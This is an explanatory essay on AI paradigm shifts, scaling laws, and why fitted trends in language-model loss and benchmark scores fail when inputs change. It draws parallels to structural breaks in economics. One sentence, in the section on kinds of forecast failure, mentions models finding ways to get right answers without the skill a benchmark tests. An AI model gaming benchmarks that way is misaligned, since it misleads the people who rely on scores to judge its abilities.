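# Paradigm shifts in AI progress and the limits of trend extrapolation

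## Training, computing power and the meaning of a paradigm

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by extending a curve fitted to past data. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily, with some reason, since several quantities in the field have followed smooth curves for years. Examples include the accuracy of language models plotted against the computing power used to train them, and scores on standard tests over time. But AI has also gone through a few changes of method, which people in the field call paradigm shifts. After each one, developers made progress by spending on something that had mattered little before. Forecasters disagree about whether a curve fitted before such a change still holds after it. Most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

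### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training the model means adjusting these weights.

Pretraining comes first. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At every position the training algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. The quantity that this procedure drives down is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts:

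loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the right one. A model that gave the right token a probability of one in four every time would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. At one in two the loss would be 0.69, and at a probability of one it would be zero. No model reaches zero on ordinary text, because most sentences could reasonably continue in more than one way.

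It is not obvious that guessing the next word should produce anything useful. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2024) reports a conjecture that the choice of task was lucky, because examples were free and plentiful and the task was hard enough that a model could only do well by learning a great deal about the world.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is an exam question, the model may well produce more exam questions instead of an answer. Post-training is everything that developers do to the weights afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge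 with an automatic check, such as the known solution of a mathematics problem or a test that a piece of code must pass. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that every laboratory used much the same sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF at the start of 2025, and that RLVR then joined it as a new major stage.

### Compute and benchmarks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It rises with the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, after years of growth at about fivefold a year. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers. A short reply needs little, but a reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and a longer chain takes more compute. Since extra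 thinking often improves the answer, the ability of a reasoning model depends partly on how much inference compute its user is willing to pay for.

A chart of total training operations per model can hide a change in what the compute is used for. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei described spending on the reinforcement learning stage as small at every company. In late 2026, the roboticist Kyle Vedder wrote in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that most training compute now went into reinforcement learning.

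Data is harder to count than compute because so much raw text is useless. Vedder gives the example of a 6.1-terabyte web scrape that shrank to 750 gigabytes after researchers removed repeated passages, cookie notices and other debris. A forecaster who counts raw text is therefore measuring something different from one who counts usable text.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, such as GPQA Diamond, a collection of doctoral-level science questions. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so every successful benchmark eventually stops distinguishing between good models, and if the questions leak into the training text, a model can score well from memory. Researchers still need benchmarks because loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Dhar notes that steady improvement at predicting text implies steady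 improvement in general intelligence only if text prediction is a good proxy for general intelligence.

### The two claims inside an extrapolation

Anyone who extrapolates a trend claims that a curve fits the past data and that the process that produced those data will continue in the same way. Anyone with the data can check the first claim, but a close fit does not establish the second.

Some round numbers from Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, make the gap easy to see. Amodei offers them purely as an illustration of how performance grows with spending: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. The line

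score = 20 + 20 × log10(cost in millions of dollars)

passes through all three points exactly. Extended, it gives 80% for a $1 billion model and 100% for a $10 billion model. For a $100 billion model it gives 120%, which is impossible. So the line must bend somewhere, despite a perfect fit, and nothing in the three points indicates where.

Forecasts based on the calendar have a further weakness, because the date only stands in for the inputs that drive capability: training compute, data, better algorithms and, lately, thinking time. Suppose that developers raise their spending tenfold every two years. Scores on Amodei's line then climb by ten points a year, and a straight line against time fits as well as the line against cost did. If spending stops growing, the line against time fails at once, while the line against cost may fit as well as ever.

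### Kuhn's paradigms and the forecaster's

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, popularized the word "paradigm" in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he argued that scientists in a mature field spend most of their time doing "normal science". They share theories, instruments and standards, and they solve puzzles that they expect to be soluble by familiar means. They ignore results that do not fit, or explain them away, for as long as they can. When the most troublesome of these anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the framework. This crisis ends in a revolution if a rival framework takes over.

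Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely, which the philosopher Margaret Masterman criticized, and in 1970 he added a postscript to clarify its meanings. In the broad sense, a paradigm is the whole set of shared commitments, and in the narrow sense it is an exemplar, a piece of work so impressive that others take it as their model, as astronomers did with Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions.

Kuhn's scheme fits the early history of AI fairly well. From the 1960s to the 1980s, much of the field wrote "expert systems", programs that applied rules obtained from human specialists. According to Dhar, extracting the rules could take years or even decades, and large collections of them behaved in ways nobody had intended. Researchers then turned to programs that learn from data. Cristianini, in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, also uses Kuhn's scheme to interpret this change,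 and stresses that researchers in a field often pass on their assumptions without stating them, through the success stories they choose to tell.

The more recent changes fit Kuhn's account less well. He held that a revolution revises existing belief and practice and loses some of the old achievements, but in language models new methods have mostly been added to old ones. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) notes that pretraining is still the required foundation for everything else. Developers also did not need a crisis to change their methods. According to Amodei, they took up reinforcement learning because the initial spending on it produced very large gains. Finally, Kuhn denied that rival paradigms share a common measure, but anyone can give the same benchmark to a model from 2022 and a model from 2026. Without that common measure, nobody could draw a trend across a change of paradigm.

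For forecasting, it is more useful to define a paradigm as a training recipe together with the inputs whose growth drives progress under it. In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi described a similar idea, the "technological paradigm", which picks out the problems worth solving and so sets the direction in which a technology improves.

Amodei's essay distinguishes a change of paradigm from two more ordinary kinds of progress. Developers can spend more, which moves them along the curve, or find efficiencies, which shift the curve. With a twofold "compute multiplier", the model that solved 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei reports that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes of 2, and occasionally of 10. On the illustrative line above, a twofold multiplier adds six points at any budget. In a change of paradigm,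 developers scale something different or add a new kind of scaling to the old. If capability under the old recipe is f(C), where C is training compute, an efficiency gain of m turns it into f(mC), while a new paradigm turns it into f(C, R), where R might be compute used for reinforcement learning. Data from the years when R was close to zero contain almost no information about its effect.

### The usual dates, and the quarrel over boundaries

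*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, lists nearly the same turning points as another popular account, *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, by the researcher Jack Morris on Freethink.

- Around 2010, deep learning: networks with many layers began to learn directly from raw images and sound, and the approach took off when one of them, AlexNet, won an image-recognition contest in 2012.
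- 2017, transformers: researchers at Google published the network design on which today's language models still rest.
- 2022, RLHF: OpenAI used human preferences to turn text predictors into assistants, first with InstructGPT and then, in November, with ChatGPT.
- 2024, reasoning models: in September OpenAI released o1-preview, which reinforcement learning had trained to produce a chain of thought before answering.

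The dates mark when the methods were first used on a large scale, not when they were invented. Morris traces the reinforcement learning methods to 1992 and the pretraining objective to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and argues that the real breakthrough each time was opening up a new source of data: a large collection of labelled images, then the web, then human judgements, then automatic checkers. That supports defining a paradigm by its inputs. Morris also suggests that the methods themselves may hardly matter, citing a team that spent about a year on a rival to the transformer and got roughly equal performance from the same data. This is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because equal performance from two designs after a year of tuning does not show that any design would have worked as well, or that all of them would have needed the same compute.

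Other observers divide the history at different points. Dhar's sequence runs from expert systems through machine learning and deep learning to "general intelligence", by which Dhar means pretrained models that work across many tasks. Dhar mentions RLHF only as an imperfect guardrail on behaviour. Vedder divides the years since 2019 by training data and objective rather than architecture: raw web text until 2023, carefully chosen text until 2024, and reinforcement learning since. Raschka identifies a new focus almost every year, with RLHF in 2022, cheap fine-tuning methods in 2023, "mid-training" (a stage between pretraining and post-training) in 2024 and RLVR in 2025. At that level of detail, the jump to reasoning models looks like one of a series of steps.

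Even Amodei has described reinforcement learning in two ways. The 2025 essay calls it a new paradigm. In February 2026, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that it had no publicly known scaling law (a fitted formula relating performance to compute, model size or data) and asked what the hypothesis behind it was. Amodei replied that it was the one from 2017, set down in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Both descriptions can be true, but a forecaster who treats reinforcement learning as a new paradigm might start a new curve in 2024, while one who treats it as part of the 2017 hypothesis might fit a single curve to everything since then.

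A calculation in Alexander's essay shows how much the expected wait for the next paradigm shift depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree, in which the size of a shift depends on how far back the branches part. He then applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine years. For something on the scale of deep learning, it is sixteen. An early arrival is more likely than those medians suggest, since the rule gives a 25% chance that the wait will be no more than a third of the current age, which is three years in the first case and about five in the second. If the same rule is applied to reasoning models, which were two years old in 2026, the median wait drops to two years.

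Measurement does not always settle where a boundary lies, because one series can run smoothly past a point where a related series breaks. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) searched 7,650 papers from ten conferences on language processing for mentions of language models. The share of papers that mentioned them rose steadily, from 35% in 2020 to 84% at the end of 2023. To test whether this growth alone could explain how often the average paper used the term, they scaled up the 2020 average of 4.29 mentions in proportion to the share. The estimates were within 10% of the actual figure for the first five conferences, but they fell short from 2022, and by the last conference of 2023 the actual figure was 168% above the estimate.

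Alexander argues that extrapolation may work even if the current approach to AI does not last. New paradigms have tended to arrive when greater scale stopped improving results under the old one, and progress has then resumed from the same place. But a trend line's fit to past data cannot show that this process will continue, so forecasters need other evidence to judge when it is safe to assume that it will.

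## Why extrapolation works while the training recipe stays the same

Developers can test an extrapolation of pretraining loss directly. They fit a scaling law to small training runs, use it to predict the loss of a much larger run, then do the larger run and compare. The best predictions have come within one percent of the actual loss for runs that used several hundred times as much training compute as the small ones.

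### Two formulas for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers that ranged from 768 parameters (another word for weights) to 1.5 billion. They found that the loss L followed a power law in each of three quantities, provided that the other two were not holding the model back:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

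L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). N excludes the parameters in the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. This exclusion later proved important.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89, whether the model starts out tiny or huge. The relation is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. Kaplan and colleagues saw such trends across more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of bending, though they noted that the loss would have to flatten out before reaching zero. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6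 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

Two years later a team at DeepMind built the flattening into its formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of the penalties, while a and b set how fast they shrink. The law usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, a model that the team trained to test it.

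To use the formula, a forecaster also needs the cost of a run. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND. In one set of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at nine fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is enough to train 5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Suppose that a developer wants to know the loss of a run 100 times larger, with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens:

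| | Fitted range | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Parameters (N) | 5 billion | 50 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^a | 0.205 | 0.094 |
| B/D^b | 0.342 | 0.179 |
| Predicted loss | 2.24 | 1.96 |

Using a hundred times the compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove, from 0.55 to 0.27. The model's typical probability for the right token rises from about one in nine to one in seven. Another hundredfold increase would halve the removable part again, to 0.14. The scaling law already includes these diminishing returns, so they are not evidence that it has failed.

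Kaplan's formula for compute gives 2.23 for the smaller run, almost the same as Hoffmann's, but 1.77 for the larger one. The two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently, so the agreement at the smaller scale is partly luck. Still, the comparison shows how two curves that nearly match within the range of the data can diverge outside it. Most of the gap at the larger scale comes from E, which Kaplan's formula lacks.

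### Predictions that came true

The most famous prediction is OpenAI's for GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to smaller models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of the run's partial results. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and the final value fell very close to the curve. However, OpenAI does not quantify the error and kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

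They can do so with Delphi, an open set of models from a project named Marin. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes its 88 training runs as sharing one architecture and one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The largest run used 10^23 FLOP. According to *About Delphi*, FriendliAI's description of the models on a hosting site, the Marin team registered a forecast of that run's loss in advance, based on runs with a three-hundredth of the compute, and the forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

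The accuracy of the forecasts depended heavily on the formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The Marin team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the 81 smaller runs was off by 0.149. That error is large, because a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only 0.27 in the example above. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula has the same weakness on Hoffmann's original data. It describes all the runs well, but when the researchers fitted it only to the smaller ones, its predictions became worse as the gap in compute widened. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, reports that estimates are generally most accurate when they come from models close in size to the target.

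### What has to stay the same

OpenAI and the Marin team each changed little besides the scale of training. Each kept the same architecture, mixture of training text and next-token prediction objective, and measured the loss on a fixed set of text throughout. The constants in a scaling law depend on these choices. When *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the Chinchilla formula to models trained on a different collection of web text, E was about 1.87 instead of 1.69. The researchers set the exponents equal to each other and got a value of about 0.35.

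Changing the training objective also changes the constants. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that learn to restore damaged text instead of predicting the next token. Their loss improved with scale at a similar rate, but the best use of a given amount of compute was to train a smaller model on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Hoffmann's law recommends. Even a modest change in architecture can produce a separate curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found separate curves for two transformers that differed only in where they placed the layers that keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range.

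The runs also have to be well tuned. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the weights. Lourie and colleagues tried different numbers of combinations of settings on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 combinations per model size, they could see no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models were the most sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore distorts results most for small models, which provide most of forecasters' data.

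A scaling law can still predict well when these conditions are not fully met. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports a run with about 130 training tokens per parameter, although the longest of the smaller runs at that model size had only about 10. The scaling law overestimated the loss every time, but only by about 1%. Other formulas are less accurate after such a change. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters and tested them on runs with other ratios. Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and one of Kaplan's formulas explained 50%.

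### Kaplan's advice and its correction

Even with the recipe fixed, the first large attempt to act on a scaling law went wrong. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer on a fixed budget who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any new compute on model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Under that advice, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

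Hoffmann's formula leads to different advice. If D is replaced by C/6N, the loss at a fixed budget depends on N alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At this point, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more text would. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore grows as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). If a and b are nearly equal, that exponent is close to zero, and the ratio barely changes with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways and concluded each time that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate.

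Much of the field had already followed the earlier advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but developers trained both on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, but divided it differently, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. This change raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from Gopher's 60.0% to 67.6%. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to be 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

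Why had Kaplan and colleagues got it wrong? Hoffmann and colleagues pointed mainly to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually in the course of a run. Kaplan's team had planned this decline for about 130 billion tokens in every case, so a measurement taken earlier came from a model whose rate was still high, and its loss looked worse than it needed to be. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it one step at a time, with these results on one of their two datasets:

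| Set-up | Best model size grows as C to the power of |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Compute of the network's last layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

Matching the learning-rate decline to each run made little difference, and the last step reached Hoffmann's result with no decline. The other corrections all concern errors that affect small models more than large ones and so change the slope of the fitted line. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from a low value, was so long that some small models had already trained on their optimal number of tokens before it ended. The reproduction of Kaplan's set-up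 gave the wrong slope even though it fitted its own data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999.

(Kaplan's team had first measured an exponent of 0.88 and then reduced it to 0.73 to allow for the batch size, the amount of text processed at each step.)

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion more simply. It used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial results for models the size of Kaplan's, left out the embeddings as Kaplan had done, and obtained an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. So Kaplan's figure may describe small models fairly well, but it misled developers because they applied it to models a hundred times larger.

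Hoffmann's constants contained errors as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which also made the result look far too certain: confidence intervals that narrow would have needed some 600,000 training runs. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a further error, which at 100 billion tokens raises the data term by about 13%. The new fit was

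L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

In the worked example, these constants give 2.22 and 1.99 instead of 2.24 and 1.96, so the loss forecast hardly changes, but the recommended amount of data changes a great deal. Hoffmann's fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The refitted one implies about 20, the ratio the team had used for Chinchilla based on its other two methods. A law can predict the loss well and still be a poor guide to how a developer should divide compute between parameters and data.

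The two fits also give different estimates of the floor, and the difference matters more as models grow. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem when they fitted the law repeatedly, each time to a fresh sample of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves were close together near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely, and a long enough extrapolation depends almost entirely on the floor.

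### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss suits extrapolation partly because it is an average over many small measurements. Porian and colleagues, for example, used 160 million tokens of test text. The probability a model assigns to each token affects its loss, so even a very weak model's loss differs measurably from a slightly better one's. Most benchmark answers are marked right or wrong, and small models may get all of them wrong, which leaves no trend to extend.

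This difference lies behind a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted these abilities. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The score is then p^10, so a steady rise in p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 takes the score from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, which looks like a sudden leap in ability.

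Schaeffer's argument explains part of what Wei observed. In their review of later research, Lourie and colleagues conclude that choosing the measure carefully removes some of the irregular behaviour but not all of it. Forecasting when a model will be able to carry out a task also requires predicting its share of correct answers, so a smooth measure helps only if it can be reliably converted into that share.

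OpenAI tried such a substitute on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Its engineers replaced the pass rate with its average logarithm, which still changes visibly when a model goes from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to solving it twice. They extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered their predictions before GPT-4's training run had finished. They sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were good for all but the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. But the method works only where small models succeed at least occasionally, so they had excluded the 15 hardest problems, which are the ones of most interest to someone trying to foresee new abilities.

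Another approach predicts the loss from compute, then the benchmark score from the loss. The second step is fairly safe as long as the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and others, in which models with equal loss had equal abilities even if they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. This correspondence does not hold when the training data differs. The loss may also be of little use for comparing models whose losses are close. In one set of training runs in *ArchSpace*, every final loss was within 1% of the lowest, yet the model with the lowest loss did not have the best average benchmark score.

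*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reviewed results from two earlier projects and found that benchmark scores on most tasks did not follow a predictable curve. As few as 39% of the tasks scaled reliably. On the others, scores rose and then fell, jumped abruptly or showed no trend, and a task that scaled predictably in one experiment could fail to do so in another. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions. These findings are compatible, because a developer with a uniform family of models can often fit a usable curve but first has to check that the particular task has one.

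A method from November 2026 deals with the zeros. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave weak models help with each problem, for example by showing them part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence their choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. They could therefore fit a single S-curve to both, in which accuracy depends on

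b1 × log10(C) + b2 × H + b3

where H is the amount of help and b1, b2 and b3 are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the ordinary benchmark.

One test of this method used the Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which every model below 10^22 FLOP scores close to zero. Using models with at most 10^20 FLOP, the method forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Over several model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. In its worst case, the standard method used two small Qwen2.5 models and forecast a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%.

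To reach this accuracy on Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues had to repeat most of the training runs with different random starting points. Without the repeats, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires problems with known, readable solutions, and the version that did best on Delphi requires a stronger model as the teacher. The method is therefore more useful to a developer choosing between training recipes at small scale than for predicting when the most advanced models will do something that no model can do yet.

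Finally, a forecast for a base model may be a poor guide to how well the product that users see will perform. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that models with similar training compute can differ widely in their scores, because post-training often brings out abilities that the base model already had but did not show.

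## How a fitted trend fails when the inputs change

A forecaster can estimate the effect of an input only if that input varied in the data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's benchmark score follows the formula

score = 20 × log10(C) + 10 × log10(R)

Here C is training compute and R is a second input, such as the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Both start at 1, so the score starts at zero. It has no upper limit. Each tenfold increase in an input adds a fixed number of points, as in Amodei's illustration. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes the same pattern for inference compute.

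For three years C grows fourfold a year while R stays at 1. Since log10(4) is about 0.6, the score rises by 12 points a year. In the fourth year R grows 1,000-fold, which adds 30 points to the usual 12, so the score rises by 42. (Real spending on reinforcement learning also grew fast from a small base, though not by this made-up factor.) After that, R takes up so much of the developers' budget that it can grow only fourfold a year, like C, and the score rises by 18 points a year.

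| Year | C | R | Actual score | Forecast from years 0–3 | Forecast from the boom year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 1 | 36 | 36 | – |
| 4 | 256 | 1,000 | 78 | 48 | – |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,000 | 96 | 60 | 120 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 16,000 | 114 | 72 | 162 |

The forecaster who fitted a line to the early years is 30 points too low in year 4 and 42 too low by year 6. The one who assumed the boom year's growth would continue is 48 points too high by year 6. A line fitted to all the data from years 0 to 4 happens to have the correct slope for the following years, 18 points a year, but it is still 12 points too low.

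Studying the early data more carefully could not have prevented the first error, because while R stayed at 1, its term was zero whatever its coefficient.

An error in the fit is harder to notice if both inputs grow fourfold a year from the start. The score then rises by 18 points a year, and a fit against C alone gives a coefficient of 30 instead of 20. Forecasts from that fit are accurate as long as R keeps pace with C.

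### Four kinds of failure

The boom in the example comes from a new input that starts to grow, and the forecast is too low because it omits that input. The forecaster's estimate for the old input remains correct throughout. Ten times the compute adds 20 points in year 6, just as it did in year 0.

A trend can also fail because the exponent on an old input changes. In the example, the coefficient of 20 plays that role. If cleaner training text raised it to 30, the score would rise by 18 points a year even if R stayed constant. On a chart of scores against time, this would look the same as R growing fourfold a year. The two causes imply different forecasts, because growth in R can hit a budget limit, while the higher coefficient would last until the training recipe changed.

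Sometimes developers run out of good text or money for compute. The forecast is then too high, even if the formula is still right.

Finally, the benchmark may stop measuring ability. Scores can approach 100% and questions can leak, but models may also find ways to get the right answer without the skill the benchmark is supposed to test. The scores could then stay on trend while forecasters learn little from them about ability.

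Several of these changes can happen at once and partly cancel out. If a new input starts growing quickly just as an old one runs out, the curve may stay smooth. This is one way a series of S-curves could add up to a steady long-run trend.

### Structural breaks in economics

Economists call it a structural break when a relation fitted to earlier data no longer holds. Whether a break has occurred depends on which variables the forecaster includes. In the example, the relation between the score and C breaks in year 4, but the relation between the score and both inputs holds throughout.

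Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, showed how to test whether new observations belong to the same relation as the old ones. With enough new data, the forecaster fits one equation to the old observations, one to the new, and one to both together. If the joint fit is much worse than the separate ones, the relation has probably changed. The test statistic is

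F = [(S − S1 − S2) / p] / [(S1 + S2) / (n − 2p)]

where S, S1 and S2 are the sums of squared errors of the joint, old and new fits, p is the number of coefficients and n is the total number of observations. With a single new observation, the test amounts to checking whether it falls inside the forecast's prediction interval. Either way, the test detects a break only after it has happened, and does not identify the cause.

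Ignoring a break can also lead to the opposite mistake of seeing no stable trend. Economists disagreed about whether a shock such as a recession pushes output off its trend permanently (the "unit root" hypothesis) or only temporarily. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard tests cannot rule out permanent effects if a series fluctuates around a trend that has broken once. After allowing for a change of level in 1929 and a change of slope after 1973, Perron found that the fluctuations in most of the series were temporary. The invented example contains both types of break, because R lifts the level by 30 points in year 4 and then steepens the slope from 12 points a year to 18.

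Robert Lucas explained why some relations break. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he argued that the equations in economic models describe people's decisions, that people decide differently when policy changes, and that a change of policy will therefore change the equations. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

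output = normal output + a × (inflation − expected inflation)

As long as people expect the same inflation every year, expected inflation is a constant, and economists who fit the equation absorb it into the intercept, as the early forecasters did with R. In the data, output is then higher when inflation is higher. But if a government raises inflation permanently, people come to expect it, the gap between actual and expected inflation returns to zero, and the extra output disappears.

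Lucas also calculated that an investment tax credit might have about 4.5 times as much effect on firms' desired capital if they expected it to last about a year as if they thought it permanent, because they would hurry to use a temporary credit. An estimate based on one kind of credit could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

### Why shifts in level do the most damage

Not every break ruins a forecast. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, simulated an economy with two variables, each depending on the previous values of both. They changed all the coefficients by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the random errors but kept the variables' long-run averages the same. The new series looked almost identical to the original. When they instead shifted only the averages, by three standard deviations, the break was obvious.

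They concluded that shifts in level, which they call location shifts, are the main cause of forecast failure. A forecast fails in this sense when it is significantly less accurate than the model's past performance would suggest. Borrowing from Kuhn, they distinguished "normal forecasting", where a poorly specified model matters, from "forecasting debacles", which are mainly due to location shifts.

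The algebra shows why. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, considered relations that, with two inputs, take the form

y = m + b1 × (z1 − k1) + b2 × (z2 − k2) + random error

where k1 and k2 are the average values of the inputs z1 and z2. A forecaster who leaves out z2 makes larger errors, but they average zero, because z2 is above its average about as much as below it. If the average of z2 then moves, every forecast is off by b2 times the size of the move. In the invented example, log10(R) goes from 0 to 3 and its coefficient is 10, which gives the error of 30 points in year 4.

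Clements and Hendry describe a real case much like the invented one. Until 1984, ordinary bank accounts in Britain paid no interest. A model predicted how much money people held in these accounts from income, inflation and the interest rate on other assets, and its equation had been stable for almost a decade. Then a change in the law allowed the accounts to pay interest, and people moved money into them. The model forecast falls in these holdings during their fastest rise on record. It left out the interest rate on the accounts themselves, which had been zero for nearly all of the period used to fit the model. Clements and Hendry conclude that if a forecast fails because of a shift that happens after it is made, no test on the earlier data can reveal the problem.

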